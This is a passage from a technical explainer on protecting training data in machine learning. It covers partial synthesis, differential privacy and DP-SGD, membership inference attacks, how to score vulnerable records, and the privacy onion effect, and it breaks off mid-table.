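Reiter's rule requires analysing every copy, but a developer usually trains one model on one data set. With a single copy, the variance in the example would be *ū* + *b*, or 0.323, and the developer could not estimate *b* by comparing copies. Khan and colleagues used a variance formula that works with one copy, but such formulas apply to quantities like averages and coefficients, not to a neural network's predictions.

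The developer could train one model on each copy and average their predictions, which takes *m* times as much computing. It could also put all the copies into one training set, but every untouched value would then appear *m* times, which might make the real parts of a record easier to memorise. If the hospital has replaced only a few cells among thousands, one copy is probably good enough for ordinary patients. For very old patients with rare diseases, though, the model's predictions could depend heavily on whether the woman's replacement bill happened to be €8,700 or €55,000.

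A single copy has the advantage of containing only one draw for each replaced cell. It also limits what the model can reveal about the real bill, as an l-diverse table does, provided the original records are not used any further in training.

An attacker may still be able to infer from the model that the woman was a patient. Suppose the model is trained on her record with a replacement bill of €24,000. An attacker who tests her real bill will probably get a low score and wrongly conclude that she was not in the data. But an attacker who knows her other attributes could try every cost band and might notice that the model gives one an unusually high score, which would suggest that the training data included a patient like her.

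Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues argue in *Synthetic Data* (2022), a report commissioned by the Royal Society, that it is more prudent to protect the trained model than to generate private data for training it. They argue that private synthetic data often fail to capture all the structure that an accurate model needs. This is a strong objection to making whole data sets synthetic, but a weaker one to replacing a few cells, since nearly all the structure remains.

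### How close to the real value?

The US Survey of Consumer Finances is one of the longest-running uses of partial synthesis. The Federal Reserve asks several thousand households about their income, assets and debts, and deliberately includes many wealthy families, who may be well known locally. Kennickell (1997), in *Multiple Imputation and Disclosure Protection*, reports that since the 1989 survey, imputed amounts have replaced some real ones in the public files.

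The Federal Reserve selected more than 350 of the 4,299 households in the 1995 survey, some for their unusual characteristics and others at random, and replaced every monetary amount in their records. Fries, Johnson and Woodburn explain in *Analyzing the Disclosure Review Procedures for the 1995 Survey of Consumer Finances* that each replacement for a reported amount had to stay within a set range of the original, such as 11% either way.

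In three experiments, Kennickell replaced the amounts for every household to test how much this range matters. The last column of the table shows how far the replacements fell below real incomes for the tenth of households with the largest shortfalls.

| Experiment | Permitted range | Real amounts as predictors | Real income above average replacement by at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±10% | Yes, until replaced | 5% |
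| 2 | No fixed range | Yes, until replaced | 25% |
| 3 | No fixed range | No | 140% |

Kennickell found the second and third experiments disappointing, but worried that the first might not protect people enough, since knowing the approximate amount could be enough to identify some families. The hospital would have the same problem, because a replacement within 11% of €412,000 would be at least €367,000, still by far the largest bill in the table.

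Fries and colleagues found that the public file gave almost the same results as the confidential one. The richest 0.5% of households held 27.9% of all wealth in the public file and 27.5% in the confidential file, a difference well within the margin of error. This shows that narrow ranges preserve the statistics, but the researchers did not measure how well these ranges protect people and called for more work on this.

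### A test of the protection

Drechsler and colleagues did measure it, using a German survey of employers, the IAB Establishment Panel. They replaced the industry and number of employees for all 7,332 establishments, because outsiders can easily look these up and use them to recognise large firms.

They first repeated a published analysis of why some employers offer training and compared the confidence intervals from the real and synthetic data. On average, the intervals overlapped by 92.8% with partial synthesis and 80.9% with full synthesis. For the average number of employees in each industry, which depends entirely on the two replaced attributes, the overlaps were 81.2% and 66.0%.

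They then simulated an attacker who knew which establishments had taken part and the true industry and size of each. The attacker found a single best match for 7,330 of them, but only 139 of these matches (1.9%) were correct. The success rate was 1.38% for establishments with fewer than 100 employees and 5.21% for those with more than 1,000. Since the attacker could not tell the correct matches from the others, Drechsler and colleagues considered the risk very moderate.

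That seems fair for this attacker, but a correct match would expose the establishment's real answers to all the other questions. An attacker who already knew some of those answers could also use them to find the right record. Drechsler and colleagues accept that an agency would have to replace more attributes before publishing the complete survey, and say that identifying those attributes is labour-intensive.

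### Combining synthesis with sampling

Drechsler and Reiter (2010), in *Sampling with synthesis*, proposed a method for agencies that publish samples of census records. The agency first replaces identifying or sensitive values in the whole census with multiple imputations, then releases samples from the resulting populations. In simulations, this gave better data than sampling first and then applying standard protections, such as making values coarser or swapping them between records. Drechsler and Reiter also developed algorithms for choosing which values to replace and illustrated the method with data from the US Current Population Survey.

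Sampling makes it uncertain whether an ordinary patient is in the data, and synthesis protects unusual patients who end up in the sample. The synthesiser can also learn from the full population, which helps with rare combinations of attributes.

But sampling alone has the advantage that the people left out have no influence on the release. Here, their records help to fit the synthesiser, so they can affect the values that replace other people's. Any one person's influence should be small unless the synthesiser is overfitted.

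### What the choice of cells reveals

Replacing only the riskiest values can reveal which ones they are. If an organisation releases two copies of its data, an outsider can compare them, and any cell that differs must be synthetic. If the hospital replaces the ten highest bills among 4,000 patients, anyone who finds a patient with a synthetic bill knows that the real one was among the ten highest.

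The hospital can make this less certain by also replacing some ordinary bills. With 40 random replacements, a synthetic bill has a 20% chance of being one of the ten highest. That is still far above the 0.25% chance for a patient picked at random, and getting it down to 1% would take 990 random replacements. (The hospital could also find the cells to replace by scoring each record's vulnerability to attack, but that would raise the same problem.)

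The Federal Reserve included random households in its selection and altered the columns that record whether each answer was original, missing or edited. Kennickell writes that users cannot tell with certainty which values have changed. Freiman and colleagues point out that such secrecy has a drawback, because researchers may be unable to analyse the data properly without knowing how an agency altered them.

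Replacing a whole column, as in the German study, avoids the problem but loses more accuracy. An outsider who can only query a trained model cannot compare copies, so the choice of cells matters less in that case, provided the organisation doesn't publish its rule for selecting them.

### Losing the tail

Across the five draws in the hospital example, the woman's replacement bill averages about €28,000, which lowers the average cost of the eight patients from about €54,000 to about €6,200. Training a model on these copies would give it no evidence that a bill of several hundred thousand euros is possible.

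The same thing happened in real data. In Kennickell's third experiment, many incomes above $100,000 came out much too low, while a few dozen very small incomes came out much too high. In the German study, partial synthesis reproduced the training analysis least well for employers with at least 1,000 staff. The confidence intervals for those employers overlapped by only 72%, no better than with full synthesis.

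Top-coding, the usual alternative, also damages the tail because it replaces every value above a threshold with the same figure, often the threshold itself. In *Multiple Imputation*, An and Little (2007) proposed two methods of drawing replacements from a model instead. In simulations, these methods led to better statistical conclusions than top-coding while still protecting the data well. An and Little also illustrated the methods with incomes from a 1995 survey of Chinese households.

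This works well if there are enough people in the tail to model it. Suppose the hospital has 30 bills above €100,000 and fits a curve to them in which the share of bills above any amount is inversely proportional to the square of that amount. It replaces all 30 with draws from the curve. About 6% of the draws would exceed €412,000, so the data would still show that such bills occur and roughly how often. Nobody could learn the woman's exact bill, although someone who found her record would know that it was above €100,000.

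If only one person in the data has a bill above €100,000, no synthesiser can describe the tail accurately without describing her. Jordon and colleagues give the example of a multi-billionaire in data about wealth. The synthetic data will either misstate the statistics for the very rich or reveal something about that person. Tran, Reimherr and Slavković (2023), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Heavy-tailed Data*, describe the same dilemma and note that earlier methods tend to fall short on either accuracy or privacy. Giving outlying people less influence on the synthesiser loses information about the tail. Modelling the tail closely with quantile regression, which predicts points such as the 99th percentile instead of the average, preserves that information but offers no formal guarantee of privacy.

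How much this matters depends on the model's purpose. A model that predicts typical costs may lose nothing, and removing one extreme bill could make it more stable. But a model meant to warn the hospital about exceptionally expensive cases needs the values that partial synthesis removes.

Developers can check for this damage by testing the model on real records kept out of training, including some with extreme bills. Jordon and colleagues recommend evaluating any final tool on real data. If the test records had gone through the same synthesiser, they would lack the extreme bills too, and the model would look more accurate than it is.

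## Differential privacy: limiting the influence of every record

Partial synthesis, like the other targeted safeguards, works only if the hospital identifies the risky records and correctly guesses what attackers know. Differential privacy requires neither, because it sets the same limit on every record's influence, whether the record belongs to the 97-year-old woman or to each of the three men with diabetes.

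### The definition

Take two data sets, *D* and *D*′, that are the same except that one contains an additional record. A randomised procedure *M*, such as a training algorithm, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if the following holds for every such pair, in both directions, and for every set *S* of possible results:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most *e*^ε, with a small allowance δ for exceptions. The guarantee applies to the procedure, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting a finished model. The procedure also has to be random, because otherwise any record that changes the result moves the probability of the new result from 0 to 1.

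Some researchers instead compare a data set with a copy in which one record has been replaced. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a procedure with a given ε under the add-or-remove definition has at most 2ε under the replacement definition.

### What the definition means for an attacker

A membership inference attack divides all possible models into those that lead it to declare a record a member and those that don't. Let *S* be the models that lead to a positive result. The probability of getting one of them is the true positive rate if the record was in the training data and the false positive rate if it wasn't. The definition then gives:

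TPR ≤ *e*^ε · FPR + δ

This inequality holds for any attack, including future ones, even if the attacker knows every other record. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) combines it with the matching inequality for negative results and finds that the attacker's advantage, TPR minus FPR, is at most (*e*^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (*e*^ε + 1).

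The definition also limits how much an attacker can learn from a positive result. If δ is small enough to ignore, seeing the model can multiply the odds that someone's record was in the training data by at most *e*^ε. A prior probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. At ε = 1, these can rise to at most 2.72 to 9, or a probability of 23%.

| ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest advantage (percentage points) | Highest belief from a 10% prior |
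|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 5 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 46 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 76 | 45% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 96 | 86% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 99.9 | 99.7% |

By this measure, an ε of 8 guarantees very little. It allows an attack's true positive rate to be up to 2,981 times its false positive rate. When Carlini and colleagues attacked unprotected CIFAR-10 models with LiRA, the ratio was 2,200 (2.2% against 0.001%).

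### Adding noise to an average

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to add random noise to a result. The amount of noise depends on the *sensitivity*, the most that one record could change the result. The Laplace mechanism draws the noise from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls exponentially on both sides, with a scale equal to the sensitivity divided by ε.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the average bill of 1,000 patients, and each bill can be at most €500,000. Changing one patient's bill can move the average by at most €500, so at ε = 1 the noise has a scale of €500. The probability density of the noise falls by a factor of *e* for every €500 of distance from its peak. Shifting the true average by €500 or less therefore makes any published figure at most *e* times as likely, as the definition requires.

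Half of all draws from this distribution are within about €350 of zero, and one in twenty is more than €1,500 away. This noise is enough to obscure the bill of €412,000, which raises the average by about €410. Because the noise is scaled to the largest permitted value, it is far more than most patients need. A bill of €5,900, for example, adds only €5.90 to the average.

The hospital could lower the ceiling to €10,000 and count any higher bill as €10,000. The scale of the noise would fall to €10, but the hospital would count the woman's bill as €402,000 less than it was, and the average would be about €400 too low. As with partial synthesis, the hospital would lose information about its most expensive cases. It would also have to choose the ceiling without looking at the bills, because a ceiling of exactly €412,000 would reveal hers.

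Averages need less noise in larger data sets. With 100,000 patients and the original ceiling, the noise scale is only €5. But adding patients does not reduce the noise needed to publish the highest bill, because one record can still change it by €500,000. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez make the same point about releasing individual records, where each published value depends entirely on one person.

### Later processing and repeated use

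Once a result satisfies differential privacy, further processing cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data. The hospital can therefore publish a differentially private model and let outsiders query, copy or modify it indefinitely.

Using the original data again weakens the guarantee. If one record can change the probability of a first result by a factor of up to *e*^ε₁ and of a second by up to *e*^ε₂, it can change the probability of both by up to the product of these factors. The epsilons therefore add up, and so do the deltas, as Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026). If a patient's record is used to train twelve monthly models, each with ε = 0.5, the total ε for that patient is at most 6.

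The total privacy loss does not grow if each calculation uses different people. *Comparative Study of Differentially Private Data Synthesis Methods* (Bowen and Liu, 2016) gives the example of a histogram. Each person belongs to only one bar, so an organisation can use its whole privacy budget on every bar.

### Training a model with DP-SGD

A trained model has no obvious sensitivity, because nobody can easily calculate how far one record might move millions of parameters. DP-SGD avoids the difficulty by limiting each record's influence at every step of training. Ordinary training calculates a *gradient* for each record in a small batch, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce the loss on that record, then moves the parameters according to the average. DP-SGD changes this as follows:

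1. **Sample.** The algorithm selects each record for the batch at random, with the same small probability.
2. **Clip.** It calculates a separate gradient for each record and shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit *C*, without changing its direction.
3. **Add noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to *C*, divides by the expected batch size and updates the parameters.
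4. **Account.** A program known as a privacy accountant calculates the total ε and δ of all steps so far, and training stops when the budget runs out.

With *C* = 1, clipping leaves a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) unchanged because its length is only 0.5. It scales a gradient of (30, 40), which has a length of 50, down to (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. This reduces the second record's influence on this step from 100 times the first record's to twice.

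Choosing records at random amplifies the privacy of each step, but adding up the epsilons of thousands of steps would still give a very large total. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) describes how a more precise method, the moments accountant, made it possible to prove an ε below 10 for the same algorithm. For example, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model for 60 passes through 60,000 images in batches of 256, which takes about 14,000 steps. With noise of 0.8 times the clipping limit, they calculated a total ε of 6.23.

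The privacy accountant covers only the steps the developer includes. Trying several learning rates and keeping the best model uses the private data in each trial. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues point out in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) that this leaks additional information and that methods for tuning privately are still immature. Programming errors can also invalidate the guarantee while the software still reports a low ε.

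### Rare cases and small groups

Noise does less damage to a pattern that many records share, because those records' gradients point in similar directions and add up. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) demonstrated this effect with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and compared accuracy on 8s with accuracy on 2s, which had about 6,000 training images.

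| Training | Accuracy on "8" | Accuracy on "2" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 6.23 | 77% | 98% |

Clipping without noise reduced the accuracy on "8" to 93%, and so did noise without clipping. Combining them reduced it much further, and longer training did not close the gap. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, compared with nearly thirty 2s. The model was poor at recognising 8s, so their gradients were long. Clipping removed most of that length, and the noise overwhelmed the rest.

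Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar patterns in several other tasks. For instance, a model that classified faces by gender lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of its 30,000 training images. A group's size was not the only factor. In a task with photographs of plants and animals, the private model did well on reptiles, although there were relatively few of them.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a more fundamental reason why rare cases fare worse. Many data sets have a long tail of unusual subgroups, some of which appear only once in the training data. A single example may represent a subgroup that will appear again, or it may be a freak case of no further use. A learning algorithm can't distinguish the two, so it has to memorise both to be as accurate as possible.

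Feldman measures memorisation as the increase in the probability that the model labels an example correctly when that example is in the training data. Differential privacy limits this increase. If a model trained without the example would label it correctly 10% of the time, including the example can raise this to at most about 27% at ε = 1. In a simulated distribution with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples were the only ones from their subgroup. Failing to fit them raised the error rate by about 7 percentage points, when the best possible error rate was about 15%.

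For example, if private models trained without the 97-year-old woman's record gave the top cost band a probability of 5% on average, models trained with it could give that band at most about 14% at ε = 1. An attacker could hardly detect her presence in the training data, but the hospital could also learn very little from her record about similar patients.

The people for whom accuracy falls most may also be those who most need protection. Truex, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability*, found that minority groups in unbalanced data were at greater risk from membership inference attacks.

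Later work confirms that the unequal effect occurs, but not in every case. Demelius and colleagues trained models on six data sets at ε = 5, first with the settings that worked best without privacy. Overall accuracy fell on all six, and the accuracy gap between groups widened on four. The results also depended on the measure. On the Adult census data, the private model had a wider gap in accuracy but not in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

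An earlier study had suggested that choosing settings specifically for private training would solve the problem. Demelius and colleagues found that choosing settings this way always improved overall performance, but narrowed the accuracy gap on only three data sets and eliminated DP-SGD's effect on the gap on only one.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse the causes mathematically for a simple image model. The noise adds the most error for groups that are small or whose distinguishing features are weak compared with the noise. This error also grows with the square root of the number of training steps when the privacy budget is fixed, because each additional step requires more noise in all the others. This helps explain why Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov could not close the gap by training longer.

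Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) report the most encouraging result in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. They used differential privacy to fine-tune models that had been pre-trained on other data. On medical images, the gaps between demographic groups were no larger than in models without privacy. A pre-trained model already recognises many useful features, so it needs to learn less from each group's private records. Xu and Chen warn that this benefit shrinks as the private data become less similar to the pre-training data.

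### The current cost in accuracy

Results for image models depend heavily on the starting point. The table's CIFAR-10 result for training from scratch comes from *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026). *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) reports the other CIFAR-10 result and the best known result for training from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. The last row comes from *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022).

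| Data and starting point | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 1 | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained on ImageNet | 8 | 92.3–93.8% |
| ImageNet, from scratch | 8 | 39.2% |
| ImageNet, pre-trained on additional images | 0.5 | 83.8% |

Without differential privacy, the pre-trained CIFAR-10 model reached 97.2% accuracy. The private versions were about four percentage points less accurate, which means they made more than twice as many errors. The loss is much larger when models are trained from scratch. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues trained ordinary CIFAR-10 models that were about 94% accurate, compared with 56.4% for the private one.

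Pre-training is so effective partly because differential privacy doesn't cover the pre-training images. This is reasonable if those images are public and harmless. Mokhtari and colleagues question how well the results transfer to sensitive data, because CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both show everyday objects. Chest X-rays and retinal scans look quite different and may be rare in public collections, so the researchers recommend also testing on them.

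Protecting only part of each record can also reduce the loss of accuracy. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* proposes a method that protects the images but not their labels, and the method reached 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. A hospital could not use it to train a model that predicts diagnoses, because the labels would be the diagnoses, which need protection.

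There is usually no comparable public data for pre-training models on tabular records, and private models trained on such records can perform poorly. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports training accuracies of 74.2% to 75.9% for private models on the Adult data at four levels of noise. About 76% of the people in the data are in the lower of its two income categories, so always predicting that category would do just as well. The decision trees that Brickell and Shmatikov trained on the same data without protection were 82.8% accurate. The failure was even clearer when Demelius and colleagues used Compas, a data set about re-arrests in the United States. Their model predicted that nobody would be re-arrested until they adjusted the settings for private training.

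*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) presents PrivTab, a model trained on millions of simulated tables rather than on the private table. Given a private table, PrivTab compresses the records into a short summary, adds noise, and makes all its predictions from the noisy summary. The simulated tables went through the same process during training, so the model has learned to allow for the noise.

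In tests on 33 data sets at six privacy levels, PrivTab predicted better than a logistic regression and a neural network trained with DP-SGD when privacy was moderate to strong. The neural network matched it only when privacy was weak. Preparing PrivTab for all the tests took 30 seconds of processor time, while the other two methods took about 400 and 130 hours. These comparisons use an ordinary logistic regression as the non-private standard, so they probably understate how much accuracy is lost to privacy compared with the best available models.

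However, TabPFN and TabICL, two leading models of the same type as PrivTab but without privacy protection, keep the sensitive records or a representation of them available when they make predictions. Alrawajfeh and colleagues attacked both using maternal health data and could detect whether the most vulnerable record was present with nearly 100% accuracy. For PrivTab, the accuracy was much closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

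PrivTab also needs limits for each column, like the hospital's ceiling on bills. In five case studies, the researchers asked a language model to suggest limits from public descriptions of the columns, without showing it any records. On four of the five data sets, these limits worked about as well as the columns' real minimum and maximum values, which would have revealed information about individuals.

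### The dispute over epsilon

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez argue that organisations must choose between a guarantee that means little and results of little use. The inventors of differential privacy considered values of ε up to 1 safe, but Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez point to uses with values above 50. At such levels, any protection comes from the noise and not from the guarantee, so the organisation has to test that protection with attacks, which the formal guarantee was mainly meant to make unnecessary.

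There is no agreed limit for ε. Bowen and Liu report that Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, called the choice of ε a social question and suggested values from 0.01 to about 1.1, or up to 3 in some cases. They also describe a US commuting data set that used 8.6. Mokhtari and colleagues recommend testing image models at ε values of 1, 3, 5 and 8.

The objection to large values is mostly right, but ε = 8 can offer more protection than the definition alone implies, because a single pair of ε and δ describes only part of the protection Gaussian noise provides. Adding just enough noise once to satisfy ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ also prevents any attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% from detecting more than about 8% of members. The many small additions of noise in DP-SGD often behave similarly. Even with this limit, a positive result could still be right about 90% of the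 time if the prior probability of membership is 10%. Alrawajfeh and colleagues state their guarantees in a form designed for Gaussian noise, which describes its protection better than ε.

Attacks are also often much less successful than the guarantee allows. To reach the limit, an attacker may need to know every training record except one, which Humphries and colleagues consider unrealistic. They note that ordinary attacks stay far below this limit when members and non-members come from the same population. This is good evidence that large values of ε can be useful in practice, but it also supports Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez's point that an organisation using such values relies on experiments.

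Their second objection, that small values of ε destroy the data's usefulness, is strongest for releases of individual records. They prefer the repaired forms of k-anonymity for such releases and consider differential privacy better suited to answering queries about data that stay private. The loss of usefulness varies much more for trained models, as the results with and without pre-training show.

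Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez also object that records with common values receive as much noise as outliers, although they need less protection. This is true when an organisation perturbs each record separately. DP-SGD instead adds noise once to the sum of the gradients, so the organisation cannot remove the noise for common records alone. This noise also affects common patterns least, as it did with the digit 2 in the MNIST experiment. A stronger objection is that protecting outliers requires more noise in the sum than common records alone would need. Some methods therefore vary the protection by record.

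In return, the organisation doesn't have to predict what attackers will do. Bowen and Liu describe a data set with ten attributes that an attacker might know and a column for HIV status. The organisation assumes the attacker will use a logistic regression, finds the model gives an HIV-positive person only a 5% chance of having HIV, and concludes the risk is low. An attacker with more information or a better method might come much closer to the truth. Differential privacy's limit on the influence of each person's record would hold against both attackers.

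Differential privacy also has a qualified advantage in handling repeated releases. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez accept that no other privacy model handles them better, but note that in practice the total privacy loss has grown from 1 or less to two or even three digits. A total that high offers almost no guarantee, but it at least shows the organisation that protection has weakened, which l-diversity does not.

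### Records that depend on each other

Differential privacy limits the influence of one record, but other records may contain much the same information. If *k* records change together, the guarantee for the group weakens from ε to *k*ε. Humphries and colleagues show that in the extreme case, where all *n* training records are copies of each other, the limit on the attacker's odds rises from *e*^ε to *e*^(*n*ε), which is too high to be useful.

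More realistically, a model trained on one hospital's patients may reveal which hospital that was, as with cluster sampling. The attacker can then guess that someone whose record looks typical of that hospital was in the training data.

Humphries and colleagues tested this kind of dependence on six data sets. In one experiment, they used a clustering algorithm to split the Adult data into two groups of similar people, trained the model on one group, and used the other as non-members. Existing attacks became much more successful, although they were not designed to exploit the difference between the groups. Across the experiments, some attacks identified members perfectly despite differentially private training.

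Humphries and colleagues stress that this isn't a flaw in differential privacy. The attacks largely detect which group a person belongs to, and would probably also flag someone from the same group whose record was not used. Removing one person's record would hardly change the result. But if the group is the patients of an HIV clinic, an attack can still harm patients by revealing that they belong to it.

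Dependence is easier to control when several records belong to the same person. CheXpert, one of the medical data sets that Mokhtari and colleagues recommend, contains 224,316 X-ray images from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient. If a patient has four images, a guarantee of ε = 1 per image allows a total ε of up to 4, enough to raise an attacker's belief from 10% to 86%. A developer can avoid this by treating all of a patient's images as one record and clipping their combined influence. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did the equivalent in an experiment with 80,000 Reddit users, where they clipped each user's whole contribution to the model instead of individual posts.

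## Finding the vulnerable records, and what happens to the rest

Targeted safeguards, unlike differential privacy, require an organisation to decide which records are risky. The organisation may overlook an exposed record, or protect the exposed records in a way that increases the risk to other people.

A selective method can look for vulnerable records by counting rare combinations of attributes, measuring how far each record is from the most similar ones, or training shadow models to see how much each record changes the model's output.

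### Counting rare combinations

The method that takes the least computation is to count how many records share each combination of quasi-identifiers and select the records in groups smaller than *k*. With *k* = 3 and sex, age and district as the quasi-identifiers, the hospital would select only the 97-year-old woman's record. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez point out that under this rule an organisation changes every record with a re-identification risk above 1/*k*. Differential privacy with a large ε, applied to individual records, can leave many of them almost unchanged.

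The result depends heavily on which quasi-identifiers the hospital chooses. If it adds treatment cost, all eight records become unique, and the count no longer distinguishes the woman from anyone else.

Counting also doesn't measure what the model learns. Suppose the hospital had a fourth man in his forties from the North with diabetes, whose bill was €300,000. He would share his quasi-identifiers with three other men, so the hospital would consider him safe. But a model that predicts costs could predict his bill correctly only by memorising it.

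### Measuring the distance to similar records

Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), in *Achilles' Heels*, proposed a score for finding the people most exposed by synthetic data. A record's score is its average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours, where the distance between two records is:

1 − (share of columns with categories) × (similarity of the categories) − (share of columns with numbers) × (similarity of the numbers)

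For the categorical columns, the similarity between two records is the fraction of columns in which they match. For the numerical columns, the organisation rescales each column to run from 0 to 1 and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two records' lists of values.

The hospital's table has four categorical columns, if age bands are included, and one numeric column. With *k* = 2, record 1 scores 0, because records 2 and 3 match it in all four categories. Record 4 matches its nearest neighbours in three of the four, so it scores 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2, or 0.2. The 97-year-old woman's record matches its nearest neighbours in only two and scores 0.4, the highest of the three.

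Her score would be the same if her bill were €3,000 instead of €412,000. A cosine compares the proportions between numbers, not their size, so with a single numerical column any two positive values count as identical. The hospital would need a distance that takes size into account. Meeus and colleagues found that their results changed little with other distances or other numbers of neighbours, but a table with so few columns is a special case.

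They tested the distance score on two data sets and two synthetic data generators. Earlier researchers had chosen records to attack because they contained a rare value or seemed improbable under a statistical model. Membership attacks performed 7.2 percentage points better on average against the records with the highest distance scores than against records chosen in those ways. With a different kind of attack, the difference was 5.2 points.

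Distances between the original values can be misleading for images, because two photographs of the same object may have very different pixels. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* measures distance in the last internal layer of a neural network, where images the network represents similarly are close together. It defines an outlier as an image with too few neighbours within a set radius, and adjusts the radius and the minimum number of neighbours until, for example, 1% of the images qualify. Attacks always worked better on these outliers than on images in general, but strong regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and differentially private training prevented the attacks.

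Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, found a similar pattern in a CIFAR-10 model that was 91.8% accurate on new images. The training images that an attack detected most reliably were mainly at the edges of their classes. The researchers mapped which pixels had determined the model's answers and often found irrelevant details, such as a red net in front of a cat. They chose the images using a single loss threshold, a fairly crude test of memorisation.

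### Measuring a record's effect on the model

Shadow models, trained on random halves of the data, measure the effect directly. Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues (2024), in the *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project*, calculate this score for each record:

*t* = (*m*_in − *m*_out) / √(*V*_in + *V*_out)

Here *m*_in and *V*_in are the mean and variance of the models' confidence in the correct answer when the record was in the training data, and *m*_out and *V*_out are the same quantities when it was not. The confidence is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. LiRA uses the same rescaling.

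In the earlier example, shadow models trained with the 97-year-old woman's record gave her cost band a probability of about 90%, and those trained without it gave about 5%. These probabilities correspond to confidences of 2.20 and −2.94. If the confidences in each group have a standard deviation of 0.8, her score is 5.14 / 1.13, or about 4.5. For record 1, with probabilities of 72% and 70%, the score is about 0.09. The man with diabetes and the €300,000 bill would probably score highly too, although none of his quasi-identifiers is unusual.

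The disadvantage of shadow models is the amount of computing they need. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues took about 29 hours to train 256 of them on CIFAR-10, compared with about seven minutes for one ordinary model. The same shadow models can score every record, because each record is in about half of the training sets. Meeus and colleagues instead trained separate shadow models for each record they attacked, which took between 1.5 and 6 hours per record. At that rate, testing 1,000 records could take up to 250 days. An organisation could therefore use distances to shortlist records and train shadow models only for those. However, it would miss people like the man with the unexpectedly large bill if the distance gave his cost little weight.

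None of these methods would select the three men with diabetes. The hospital would rate their records among its safest because they are so alike, but that similarity also lets a colleague learn their diagnosis. Vulnerability scores measure how much a model depends on one record, so an organisation must check separately for groups that share a confidential value.

### How stable the rankings are

Training is partly random, so an organisation that repeats the whole procedure will get somewhat different scores. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues ran it 12 times on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, changing only the random seeds. After each run, they ranked the images by a score based on LiRA's likelihood ratios. The rankings were broadly similar, with an average correlation of 0.83 between pairs of runs, but they agreed much less about the most vulnerable images.

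| Images selected in each run | Shared by two runs, on average | Selected in all 12 runs | Selected in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1%) | 26 | 6 | 158 |
| 500 (1%) | 330 | 134 | 1,153 |
| 5,000 (10%) | 4,157 | 2,633 | 7,851 |

Most of the differences between runs involved images near the cutoff. When an image was in the top 1% in one run but not in another, it was still in the other run's top 6% about 90% of the time. An organisation that wants to protect the 500 most vulnerable records should therefore select considerably more than 500, or combine several runs.

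Selecting every image that the attack flagged at a very low false positive rate gave less consistent results than ranking. At a rate of 0.001%, the attack flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12 runs.

With enough computing, the scores become almost perfectly stable. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) scored the same 50,000 images twice, using 100,000 models each time. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.9998, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most vulnerable images were the same in both. This suggests that much of the variation between scores based on fewer models is noise that averages out, and that an image's average vulnerability depends on the data and the training method. However, an organisation releases one model, which may expose a record that most other models trained the same way would not.

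### The privacy onion effect

Once an organisation has found its most vulnerable records, the obvious response is to delete them and train the model again. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes:

1. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the images, which took about 1,000 hours of processing on graphics chips, and calculated how often LiRA correctly judged whether each image had been in the training data.
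2. They removed the 5,000 images on which the attack succeeded most often. Many were unusual, and some had the wrong label.
3. They trained new models on random halves of the remaining 45,000 images and repeated the attack.

To predict the result, they calculated the original attack's success rate on those 45,000 images. If an image's vulnerability did not depend on the other images, deleting the 5,000 should have left this rate unchanged. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.01%. The last column applies each success rate to the half of the images that a typical model was trained on.

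| Images attacked | True positive rate | Training images detected per model |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000, before removal | 1.5% | 375 |
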